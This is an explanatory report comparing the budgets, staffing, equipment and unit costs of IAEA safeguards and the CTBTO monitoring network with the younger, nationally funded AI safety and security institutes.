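# IAEA and CTBTO Verification Budgets Compared with National AI Safety and Security Institutes

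## What are these bodies, and how are they paid for?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) are intergovernmental bodies in Vienna that check whether states keep their promises about nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and nuclear plants, and the CTBTO runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion. AI safety and security institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. They are much younger, with the earliest dating from late 2023. Politicians and company heads have repeatedly called for "an IAEA for AI", so it is useful to know what the nuclear bodies cost and how far the AI institutes are from that scale. The budgets are hard to compare directly because the bodies do different jobs, hold different legal powers and are funded differently.

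### The IAEA

The IAEA opened in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. It has always worked both to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology in power generation, medicine and farming and to make sure that civilian nuclear programmes do not contribute to weapons programmes. Noah Mayhew of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation says in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) that the two missions have always had equal standing. The Agency now has 180 member states and about 2,500 staff.

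IAEA safeguards are the inspections, accounting and monitoring the Agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains that a state first declares what nuclear material it has, where the material is and what it is for, and the Agency then verifies the declaration independently. The US Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement (CSA) Basics* says that a state under the standard type of agreement must report the location, chemical composition and amount of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, provide design information on its facilities, and give advance notice of larger imports and exports. Inspectors then visit, sometimes on a fixed schedule, at short notice or unannounced. Between visits, seals and surveillance cameras show whether anyone has moved or opened anything.

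IAEA verification rests on binding agreements. Under Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and most existing safeguards agreements come from that obligation. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force at the end of June 2025. The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material in question. The state may send an official with them, provided that this does not slow them down. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Agency itself can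 cut off assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend the rights of membership. Harsher penalties are up to the Security Council or individual governments.

How much the IAEA can check depends on the wording of each state's agreement. Some states with little or no nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that suspends most of the usual checks, and the IAEA now says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The system therefore depends on consent, as most international arrangements do, but it differs in that a state that has consented is under a legal duty and cannot simply turn inspectors away when a visit is inconvenient.

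Safeguards are only one part of the Agency's work. In its budget document, the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the Agency divides its work into six major programmes:

1. nuclear power, from uranium mining to waste, and the science behind it
2. the use of nuclear methods in health, farming, water supply and the environment
3. nuclear safety and security, which covers accidents, radiation and theft
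4. verification, which is mostly safeguards
5. general management, policy and administration
6. the running of aid projects in member states, which the Agency calls technical cooperation

Verification is the largest of the IAEA's six programmes and takes 39% of the money that members pay for running costs. The whole IAEA budget overstates the cost of nuclear inspections because it also covers cancer care, crop research and reactor safety. The 39% slightly understates it, since the inspectors also rely on the lawyers, accountants and managers of the fifth programme. The third programme is easy to confuse with verification because of its name, but it mostly helps states prevent accidents and protect their own material from theft or sabotage, rather than checking on those states.

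### The CTBTO

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, of any size and for any purpose. It has not entered into force because 44 specific states must ratify it first. These states all took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. As of August 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, including only 35 of the 44, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

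Strictly speaking, the CTBTO does not exist yet. People use the name for a Preparatory Commission, which the signatory states set up in November 1996 to prepare for the treaty taking effect. Signing the treaty is enough for membership, so the Commission's 187 members include the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it. Its staff form a provisional secretariat that is now nearly thirty years old.

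The CTBTO's Preparatory Commission already operates the treaty's monitoring network, as the signatories told it to do before the treaty enters into force. The stations of this network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the atmosphere and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By mid-2025, 301 of the 321 planned stations were in place. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, which processes it and passes the results to governments. The system detected all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, and signatories had the data in near real time. This is the best evidence that a preparatory body can do real verification work, though it covers only tests that North Korea itself made public.

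The CTBTO cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty is in force. In the meantime, it keeps a roster of about 240 "surrogate" inspectors and runs field exercises, with the next large one planned for Namibia in 2026 after Sri Lanka withdrew as host. Part of the budget therefore pays for a capability that the organisation cannot yet legally use. The CTBTO describes its data centre as supporting the verification responsibilities of states, and the states decide whether a signal means that somebody has broken the ban. At the IAEA, by contrast, the Agency's own staff draw the conclusions about each country.

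### The AI institutes

The AI institutes are not based on a treaty. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs within days of each other in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British AI Safety Institute grew out of a government taskforce set up earlier that year. The American one became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Japan followed in early 2024, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea had institutes by the end of that year. Several of these governments and the European Union formed an international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

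Two of the institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and emphasised dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a brief to do national-security testing and support American industry. Because similar organisations now have "safety", "security" or "standards" in their titles, "AI institute" is the simplest common label.

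The core of their work is evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers may give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes, or try to get around its refusals and see what information it then provides. To do this before a model is released, an institute needs the cooperation of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Most institutes rely on this kind of cooperation. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which has legal powers under the AI Act to demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

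### Checking a promise and measuring a product

Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or monitoring, whether a party does what it has promised. Testers use an evaluation to learn something about a product. The two can look alike because inspectors also spend much of their time measuring things, but inspectors compare their results with what the party promised.

An IAEA inspector who weighs a cylinder of uranium compares the result with the weight the operator declared. The state is legally responsible for that declaration, so an unexplained gap raises the possibility that it has broken its agreement. A tester at an AI institute might find that a new model completes 30 out of 50 hacking tasks, but has no declaration or agreed limit to compare that result with. The result may be alarming, and the developer or the government may act on it, but it isn't evidence that anyone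 has broken an agreement.

A verification body needs enough money to monitor everything its agreements cover, year after year, because a plant it skipped would be the obvious place to cheat. An AI institute can choose which models and risks to test, and it can stop when staff or computing time runs out, so even a small institute can do useful work.

The nuclear bodies mostly verify compliance with agreements, while the AI institutes mostly measure the properties of products. These roles can overlap, because some developers have published commitments on handling dangerous capabilities, and an institute could check whether they honour them. The EU's rules push the AI Office toward this kind of checking.

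### Three ways of paying

Both nuclear bodies are funded mainly by assessed contributions, which are compulsory membership fees divided according to a scale. The IAEA's General Conference, where every member has a vote, sets the agency's scale each year, as in the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The Statute requires the scale to follow the principles the United Nations uses for its own budget, so richer countries pay more. Safeguards are among the expenses members share in this way. The CTBTO's *The Organization* also lists assessed contributions as that body's main source of funds.

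Assessed contributions are the steadiest kind of funding for an organisation with permanent staff. Salaries and benefits take 74% of the IAEA's regular running costs, and an agency can hardly train inspectors over several years using voluntary contributions that may stop. But governments can pay late for quite some time without penalty, because an IAEA member loses its vote only when it owes two full years of contributions, and even then the General Conference may make an exception. The Agency ran short of cash in 2023 and recovered only in 2024, after members responded to its difficulties. The total is also hard to raise, because an increase needs a two-thirds majority among governments that would all have to pay more.

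Voluntary contributions are payments on top of the assessed share. They can arrive quickly and in large amounts when a donor cares about a subject, and donors often specify their purpose. The CTBTO has used money from the European Union and Japan, and contributions in kind from the United States, to improve its detection of radioactive gases. The risk is that the work follows donors' interests and stops when those interests change. Some programmes are much more exposed to this risk than others. In the IAEA's plan for 2026, about 85% of the money for nuclear security lies outside the regular budget, compared with less than a quarter for verification.

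An AI institute usually depends on a line in a national ministry's budget. Britain and the United States could set up institutes within months because each needed only its own government's decision, with no scale of contributions to negotiate and no foreign parliaments to persuade. The same government can cut the funding or change the institute's purpose just as quickly, and the renamings of 2025 needed no one else's agreement. If the host government loses interest, no other members are obliged to keep paying.

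### The budget terms

The nuclear bodies' accounts use several terms that are easy to mix up, so an invented example may help. Suppose three countries, A, B and C, set up an inspectorate and agree to pay 50%, 30% and 20% of its costs. For the first year they approve a *regular budget* of €100 million, which is the part of the funding that members must pay. A owes €50 million, B €30 million and C €20 million. Of this, €97 million is *operational* and covers salaries, travel and other running costs. The remaining €3 million is *capital*, for things that last many years, such as laboratories and large computer systems.

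The inspectorate's plan for the year, however, contains €130 million of work. The €30 million that the regular budget does not cover is *unfunded*, so the director has to look for donors. Country B then offers €12 million beyond its share to put new cameras in certain plants, which is an *extrabudgetary contribution*. The last €18 million of work waits or never happens. A reported budget of €130 million would include money that nobody had paid. The IAEA's "total resources" for 2026 can mislead in the same way, because nearly a quarter of the total is for activities that its regular budget does not fund.

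In the second year prices rise by 4%, so the same work costs €104 million. If the members approve €104 million, the budget has *zero real growth* and pays for no more inspections than before, despite the extra cash. If they approve €100 million again, it has *zero nominal growth*, which is a cut in real terms because the money now buys only what about €96 million bought a year earlier. After another year of 4% inflation and an unchanged budget, it buys what €92.5 million did at the start.

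The IAEA secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, with a 3.8% price adjustment each year, but the member states settled on zero nominal growth. When the draft update for 2027 came before a committee of the Board in May 2026, the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, objected that omitting the adjustment again meant another 3.8% reduction. That figure comes from the Agency's own formula, which adds a correction of 1.8 points to forecast consumer-price inflation in the euro area. Measured against the consumer-price forecast alone, the loss would be about 2% a year.

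## What does the IAEA safeguards system cost, and what does the money buy?

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026, set at zero nominal growth, is €442.1 million, with €436.1 million for running costs and €6.0 million for capital. Members' assessed contributions supply €439.0 million, and the Agency expects nearly all of the remaining €3.1 million to come from interest. In May 2026 the G-77 and China referred to the two-year plan as approved, although the update for 2027 was still a draft.

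Nuclear Verification, the programme that includes safeguards, gets €171.4 million for running costs, the same as in 2025. The IAEA's plan for the year includes another €52.3 million of verification work and equipment, but members are paying for only €1.0 million of that.

Nuclear Verification in the 2026 budget, in millions of euros:

| Budget line | Regular budget, running costs | Regular budget, capital | Unfunded running costs | Unfunded capital | Total |
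|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 19.7 |
| Safeguards Implementation | 150.1 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 11.1 | 195.8 |
| Other Verification Activities | 3.2 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Whole programme | 171.4 | 1.0 | 40.2 | 11.1 | 223.7 |

The total of €223.7 million includes €51.3 million of work for which the Agency still has to find donors. Members have committed the other €172.4 million, so spending on verification in 2026 should fall between €172.4 million and €223.7 million. Capital depends most heavily on donors, since members cover only €1.0 million of the €12.1 million the Agency wants to invest in verification this year.

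The €171.4 million is the most reliable single figure for what the system costs to run, because the Agency spends nearly all of its regular budget. It used 99.8% of that budget in 2025, up 1.6 percentage points from 2024, according to an EU statement on the accounts. This year may differ, because by June the Director General was warning that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August (EU, 2026).

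The plan's total for 2027 is 4% lower, at €214.2 million, but running costs in the regular budget stay at €171.4 million. The drop comes from the requests to donors rather than from members cutting inspections. Those requests fall by €5.3 million for running costs and €4.3 million for capital.

These figures leave out verification's share of the Agency's administration programme, which costs €94.6 million. Verification accounts for about half of the running costs of the other five programmes. If it also carried half of the administration, its cost would rise by about €47 million, to roughly €219 million. Half is a generous share, because the Agency would need a director general and a governing board even if it inspected nothing. The similar €223.7 million figure in the table adds work that may not happen, rather than administration that members already pay for.

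Safeguards Implementation takes 88% of the programme's running costs. It pays for the inspectors and for the chemists, technicians, statisticians and image analysts who support them from Austria. Management and shared services include €13.5 million for verification's share of the services that all Agency programmes use. The Agency also expects to recover about €1.5 million of its costs under certain safeguards agreements.

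### The staff

Salaries and benefits come to €324.1 million across the Agency, or 74% of running costs. If the share is the same in verification, about €127 million of its €171.4 million goes on staff. The Agency has about 2,500 employees, so the average is around €130,000 a year each, and €127 million would pay for about 980 people. The real number is probably somewhat lower. Voluntary contributions pay for some of the 2,500, so each post in the regular budget must cost more than €130,000.

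Given that estimate, the figure of "some 800" highly trained Agency inspectors in Carlson and Tilemann's (2026) commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network looks too high. It would leave fewer than 200 other people in the Department of Safeguards to run the laboratories, maintain the cameras, process the states' reports and write the evaluations. Eight hundred is a believable size for the whole department.

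The intake of new inspectors supports the same conclusion. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 11 new inspectors completed the introductory course in the year to June 2025, and another 11 had started it in March. Even at 22 a year, the Agency would need about 36 years to replace a corps of 800. The time inspectors spend in the field also supports it. Massimo Aparo, who heads the department, said that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Spread over 800 people, that is about 18 days each, which is very little for someone whose main job is to inspect.

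Training is slow, and much of it takes place outside Vienna. The introductory course lasts six months and has ten modules, and the year's group also completed three full inspection exercises. That year the department ran 47 different courses for its staff in 78 sessions. It held 34 of the sessions away from headquarters, mostly at working nuclear plants that member states made available. The Agency owns no enrichment plant or power reactor where new inspectors could learn, so it could not easily buy this practice.

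Most of the department works in Vienna, with regional offices in Tokyo and Canada. Its inspectors belong to the Divisions of Operations or to a separate office for Iran. Much of the remaining work is analysis. For each country, a state evaluation group of staff with different expertise plans the year's checks, collects the results and assesses them.

### Equipment and laboratories

At the end of June 2025 the Department of Safeguards had about 55,600 items on its equipment register, bought for over €259 million. They include handheld detectors, cameras, laboratory instruments, computers and software, and the department uses them at headquarters and in 59 states. With buildings and other infrastructure, its assets were worth €313 million.

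Without cameras and seals, inspectors would have to stand guard over nuclear material. They had to remove the older metal seals and send them to Vienna, where staff examined them for tampering. The Agency is replacing these with seals that inspectors can check on site. A laser system can monitor a whole store by detecting anyone who crosses a curtain of light around the material, so the Agency does not have to seal every cask. Five facilities in four states had such a system by the end of 2024.

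The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. These figures come from a video shown at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The Agency says its digital cameras, electronic seals and automatic monitors worked on more than 99.9% of the occasions when it used them.

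Many of these devices send their data directly to Vienna or a regional office, which the Agency calls remote data transmission. Inspectors then don't have to visit a plant just to collect recordings, and technicians notice early when a device begins to fail. Inspectors still have to review the images, but the Agency has started to use image-recognition software to help. It has authorised the software at seven facilities in Canada, where it has substantially cut the hours inspectors spend on review. Remote monitoring has also helped in Ukraine, where the war has restricted physical access to some plants.

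Automation saves inspectors' time, but the equipment wears out. If the registered items last ten years on average, which is an assumption, the department has to spend about €26 million a year to replace them. The regular budget allots €18.8 million to equipment and software for the whole Agency, plus the €1.0 million of capital for verification. The department expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing its present equipment will cost more than the funding it has received for this purpose in the past.

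The laboratories analyse samples to answer questions that instruments in the field cannot. The Safeguards Analytical Laboratory is in Seibersdorf, a town south of Vienna. Its Nuclear Material Laboratory measures uranium and plutonium samples to check a state's accounts. Its Environmental Sample Laboratory looks for minute traces, often in dust that inspectors have wiped from surfaces, which may reveal undeclared material or activities. Another 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission share the analysis. The Agency regularly gives them the same samples to measure and compares their results, because an accusation against a state could rest on a single measurement. The Agency and its Japanese partners also run an on-site laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan, which analyses the site's nuclear material samples.

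Shipping samples takes time and paperwork, so the Agency has looked for ways to avoid it. It has a portable method for measuring the enrichment of uranium gas at enrichment plants, to detect undeclared production of highly enriched uranium sooner.

### One plant through a year

Suppose a plant makes fuel for power reactors out of low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. Its country has the standard safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the Agency more information and access to more places.

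The year's work begins in Vienna, where the state evaluation group sets out the routes by which the country could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which a first nuclear explosive could not be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or low-enriched uranium containing 75 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One route for this country would be to take fuel material from the plant and enrich it further in a secret facility. The group estimates whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Short routes and sensitive materials get more checks. The group then chooses the year's checks and writes a plan, which the department reviews. Staff time for this comes out of Safeguards Implementation.

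The plant's operator weighs and measures the uranium that enters and leaves and records it in a ledger. The country's nuclear authority uses the ledger to prepare reports and sends them to the Agency, probably through an online portal that 127 states had joined by June 2025. The operator and the national authority pay for the measuring and reporting. The Agency pays for the portal and for the staff who check the reports, again out of Safeguards Implementation.

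Safeguards Implementation also pays for the technicians who install and repair the plant's cameras and seals. Large purchases come under the capital budget, where the Agency depends on donors. Support programmes such as those run by the EU and its member states donate some equipment.

Once a year the plant's operator measures all the nuclear material on site and gives the inspectors a list. They compare it with the ledger, select containers at random, weigh them and hold a radiation detector against them to estimate the enrichment. They take samples from a few containers for the laboratory and wipe surfaces for dust. They also check the seals and review the camera recordings. At other times they may arrive at short notice. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, they usually give 24 hours' notice for places that the additional protocol opens to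 them, but can give as little as two. Safeguards Implementation pays for inspectors' salaries and travel.

The samples go to Seibersdorf or to one of the outside laboratories. The Agency uses the results to correct the operator's measurements, which may be slightly wrong even if no one has cheated. A particle of highly enriched uranium in the dust would be more serious, because a plant of this kind should not have any. The Safeguards Implementation budget also pays for the work at Seibersdorf, though major new laboratory equipment may come from capital funds.

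Statisticians then draw up a material balance, as the Agency does for every plant that handles loose material and holds or processes more than one significant quantity in a year. The calculation is simple:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant began the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, received 400 tonnes and shipped 390 tonnes. It should have 110 tonnes left, but the stocktaking finds 109.9 tonnes, which is 100 kg short. Some difference is normal, because no scale is perfect and a little material sticks to pipes and filters. If the combined measurement error is 0.1% of the 400 tonnes that passed through, or 400 kg, a gap of 100 kg is well within it. At an enrichment of 4%, the missing uranium contains 4 kg of uranium-235, a small fraction of the 75 kg in a significant quantity. A gap of several tonnes, or a small gap in the same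 direction every year, would lead to further questions.

At the end of the year, the state evaluation group combines the plant's results with everything else the Agency knows about the country, including satellite images, trade data and published information. Committees review the group's report, and management has separate teams review a selection of reports again. The Agency then states a conclusion for the country as a whole rather than for the plant. Because this country has an additional protocol, it can receive the broadest conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Without the protocol, the Agency could vouch only for the material the country had declared. The evaluators' time falls under Safeguards Implementation, and the management and administration lines cover the senior officials and lawyers who deal with the result.

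A single budget line of €150.1 million thus covers nearly every step the Agency pays for. Pricing each step would require the time sheets of everyone involved, so the best available substitute is to divide the total by what the Agency did in a year.

### Workload and unit costs

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 in-field verification activities, covering the 190 states with safeguards agreements. They took place at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities", places such as universities or hospitals that hold only small amounts of nuclear material. For 2025, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an article on the newest safeguards statement from the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, reports nearly 3,000 activities at over 1,400 locations, again covering 190 states.

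The number of in-field verifications has hardly changed for years. The Agency made 3,011 at 1,314 locations in 2018, up from 2,843 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News. It now covers nearly 100 more locations with about the same number of visits, so each location gets slightly fewer. This may be a loss of coverage, or cameras and better planning may have replaced some visits. When the Agency revised its method for planning each country's checks, it found that the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of the countries affected. The new method shifted attention to more sensitive material and needed hardly any additional inspectors.

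Dividing the €171.4 million by these counts gives rough unit costs. The 2025 counts fit this sum best, because verification received the same amount in 2025 as in 2026.

| What the €171.4 million is divided by | Count | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Locations, 2024 | over 1,300 | about €132,000 |
| Locations, 2025 | over 1,400 | about €122,000 |
| In-field activities, 2024 | over 3,000 | about €57,000 |
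| In-field activities, 2025 | nearly 3,000 | about €57,000 |
| Calendar days in the field, 2023 | over 14,000 | about €12,000 |
| States, 2025 | 190 | about €900,000 |

The cost per location or activity depends on how much of the budget one includes. Dividing the whole €223.7 million by the 2024 counts gives about €172,000 per location and €75,000 per activity. Counting only Safeguards Implementation gives about €115,000 and €50,000.

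Cost per conclusion is a poor measure, although conclusions are what the safeguards system ultimately produces. The Agency drew conclusions for 175 states in 2024 and for 179 in 2025, when 11 states remained without one. The increase came from four more states giving up the old form of agreement that rules out a conclusion, not from more inspections. This cost the Agency little beyond the effort of persuading them.

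Sites also vary widely around these averages. An activity lasts between four and five days on average, based on 14,000 days in the field and about 3,000 activities, but it can take a single afternoon at a university or several weeks at a large plant. In mid-2025, 99 states had a protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material, and most of them need few visits or none. The Agency keeps equipment in only 59 states, which suggests how concentrated the work is.

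Plutonium is the most expensive material to check. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, might separate eight tonnes of it a year. With the same 0.1% measurement error as in the fuel plant, the uncertainty would be 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, compared with about a fifth of one in the fuel plant. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on the accounts at such a plant. They need to measure far more often, install more instruments and watch the process while it runs, which is why the Agency has a laboratory on the site at Rokkasho. The average counts a reprocessing plant as one location, the same as a university with a few grams of uranium.

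Fieldwork, including preparation and reports, accounts for only about a fifth of the €57,000 average cost of an activity. An employee who costs €130,000 a year and works some 220 days costs about €600 a day. The whole Agency spends €18.2 million a year on travel, and even if inspectors used all of it, the cost would be €1,300 for each of their 14,000 days in the field. A day on site therefore costs at most about €1,900 in pay and travel, and an average activity about €9,000. Allowing as many days again for preparation and reports raises this to about €12,000. This rough estimate mixes figures from different years, but it would have to be far off to change the conclusion that most of the money goes on the people, instruments and laboratories behind the visit.

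One more inspection at a familiar type of plant would cost much less than €57,000, since the laboratory and the evaluation group already exist. A new type of plant can cost far more than €132,000, and the spending starts years before it opens. Japan is building a factory at Rokkasho for fuel that contains plutonium and expects to complete the main building in March 2028. The Agency has already had special measuring systems built and tested for the factory's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium, and its staff keep visiting the site to check the building against its design. The Agency has been doing the same in Finland at an underground store for spent fuel, where inspectors won't be able to count the fuel after the tunnels are filled in.

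## What does the CTBTO monitoring network cost, and what does the money buy?

The CTBTO's budget for 2026 is US$139.31 million, the same as in 2025 and less than a third of the IAEA's regular budget. Members pay in two currencies, $80.6 million and €58.7 million, which limits the effect of exchange rate changes. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the official total counts each euro as one dollar. At the rate the CTBTO used in July 2025, €0.856 to the dollar, the budget is worth about $149 million, or €128 million. The official total therefore understates the budget by about 7% when compared with other dollar figures.

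### Where the money goes

*Navigating the CTBTO* (Mayhew and Höfter, 2024) lists seven programmes in the secretariat. The main ones cover the monitoring stations, the International Data Centre in Vienna and preparations for on-site inspection. The others are evaluation and audit, support for the governing bodies, administration, and legal and external relations.

The CTBTO published a breakdown of its 2007 budget by area of activity. The table applies those proportions to the 2026 total and shows the resulting amounts beside staff numbers for the end of 2025.

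| Area | 2007 budget, $ million | Share | Same share of the 2026 budget, $ million | Staff, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stations | 36.6 | 32% | about 44 | 78 |
| International Data Centre | 45.3 | 39% | about 55 | 103 |
| On-site inspection | 6.8 | 6% | about 8 | 33 |
| Evaluation and quality management | 2.0 | 2% | about 2 | 4 |
| Administration, governing bodies and other | 24.2 | 21% | about 29 | 107 |
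| Total | 114.9 | 100% | 139 | 325 |

About 80% of the organisation's money since 1997 has gone to verification, close to the 79% given by the 2007 proportions. The split within verification is less certain. On-site inspection now has a tenth of the staff, and its large field exercise in Namibia falls in 2026, so its true share is more likely to be between $8 million and $14 million.

The inspection division trains the surrogate inspectors, maintains their equipment and writes the manual they would follow. It is also trying to close gaps in its methods, such as drilling and measuring argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion produces in the surrounding rock. The exercise in Namibia will be the first of its size since one in Jordan in 2014.

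The CTBTO secretariat had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025, up from 312 a year earlier. If they cost as much as the average IAEA employee, they account for about €42 million, or a third of the budget, a much smaller share than at the IAEA. The CTBTO spends a larger share of its budget than the IAEA does on equipment and contractors. It committed $96.0 million to purchases in 2025, though some of that may pay for work in later years, so it isn't a share of one year's budget. The spending is consistent with a small staff that manages other people's work. Local operators, usually at an institute in the host country, look after the stations from day to day.

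### From an explosion to a bulletin

The treaty names the sites for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Many are on remote islands or in Antarctica. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities, or 91%. A certified station meets the technical specifications and sends its data to Vienna over a secure link in a form that would reveal tampering.

| Type of facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
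|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Waves through the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | Waves through the ground, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles in the air and, at 40 stations, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |
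| Radionuclide laboratory | Traces in samples that need closer analysis | 16 | 14 |

The CTBTO has added only five certified facilities in the five years since the end of 2020, when it had 302. Of the 30 still uncertified, eight are installed, work has not begun on 13, and the rest are at stages in between. Money only partly explains the slow pace. The CTBTO credits recent progress to political agreements with host governments that had long done little.

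Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record waves from an explosion and can show where and when it happened, but a large chemical explosion produces similar waves. Only the radionuclide stations can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, by finding the radioactive products of the reaction. Radioactive particles tend to stay underground when a test is well buried, so the most useful evidence is often xenon, a gas that doesn't react with rock and can seep out through cracks.

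Seismic waves from a nuclear test in a tunnel reach the nearest monitoring stations within a minute or two and distant ones within about twenty minutes. Each primary station sends its readings to Vienna in near real time over the Global Communications Infrastructure, a closed network of satellite, cellular, internet and land connections that carries about 36 gigabytes a day. The contractor's target is for the links to be available 99.5% of the time. Availability in 2025 was 96.6%, and the shortfall was mostly due to long power cuts and building work at some stations. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6%.

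At the data centre, software searches for signals from different stations that could have come from the same event. In 2025 a working group of member states approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA for this step. It uses Bayesian statistics to work out which events best explain the signals from the whole network. Human analysts then check the program's list of events, remove false ones and correct the rest to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

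Every member receives the location, magnitude, time and depth of a suspected test within hours, according to a CTBTO fact sheet (2022). Radioactive evidence takes longer because the wind has to carry it to a station. When a station detects radioactive material, the data centre uses weather records to calculate where the air came from. Xenon readings need careful interpretation because the amount in the air varies a great deal even without a test. The CTBTO has three mobile detectors in Japan to measure this background.

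Members can get the raw data as well as the bulletins, so a government with its own seismologists can redo the analysis. About 2,000 people in 153 countries have access. The other 34 signatories pay their share of the budget but do not yet use the data. Since 2022 the CTBTO has run a programme to help such countries, through which 17 have set up or revived a national data centre.

### Building the network and running it

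Between 1997 and 2025 the CTBTO had total resources of $3.15 billion, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025), which converts the euro part at the July 2025 rate. Of this, $557.6 million, less than a fifth, was for the Capital Investment Fund, which pays for installing and upgrading stations. The rest was for operating the network, analysing the data, preparing for inspections and running the organisation.

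The $557.6 million in capital spending works out to about $1.85 million for each of the 301 stations installed by mid-2025. This is only a rough estimate of what a station costs to build. It includes later upgrades, which raise the figure, but it understates today's cost because most of the money was spent when the dollar was worth more and some countries contributed stations that already existed. Rebuilding the whole network today would probably cost well over $557.6 million.

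Capital spending has taken up a smaller share of the money as the network has filled out. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CTBTO PrepCom Meeting* (2000) reported a 2001 budget of $83.5 million, with just over half for building or upgrading stations. In 2025 the Capital Investment Fund supplied $23.5 million, or 15%, of the $158.0 million that the CTBTO spent. Total spending was higher than that year's budget partly because it included surplus money from earlier years.

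The best figure for the stations' running costs comes from the CTBTO's annual report for 2020 (CTBTO, 2022). That year the organization paid $19.0 million under fixed-price contracts to operate 183 facilities and carry out preventive maintenance on them, an average of about $104,000 each.

Dividing the whole 2026 budget by the number of facilities gives a much larger sum, and the answer depends on which facilities one counts.

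| Money counted | Facilities counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget | 337 planned | about $413,000 |
| 2026 budget | 307 certified | about $454,000 |
| 2026 budget | 217 planned, without auxiliary seismic stations | about $642,000 |
| Operating contracts, 2020 | 183 under contract | about $104,000 |

The $413,000 average is a fair measure of what members pay for a monitoring system of this size, but it is about four times what an average station cost to operate in 2020. Most of the difference pays for the data centre, the communications network, the inspection programme and administration, and these costs would hardly fall if the network had ten fewer stations. The average also counts facilities that do not exist yet and 120 auxiliary stations whose upkeep is mostly the host countries' responsibility.

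The stations vary just as widely. A seismic station may be little more than a sensitive instrument in a vault with a power supply and a computer. Some hydroacoustic stations have instruments far out at sea, connected to the shore by a seabed cable. One at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, has a damaged main cable. To repair it, the CTBTO has had to order a new section, find a suitable ship and plan a voyage for 2026.

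### The North Korean tests

The CTBTO's figures for the first and last of North Korea's six announced tests show how the network's performance changed.

| | 2006 test | 2017 test |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations that contributed to the location | 22 | 189 |
| Magnitude | 4.08 | 6.07 |
| Area within which the data centre placed the test | 880 km² | 109 km² |

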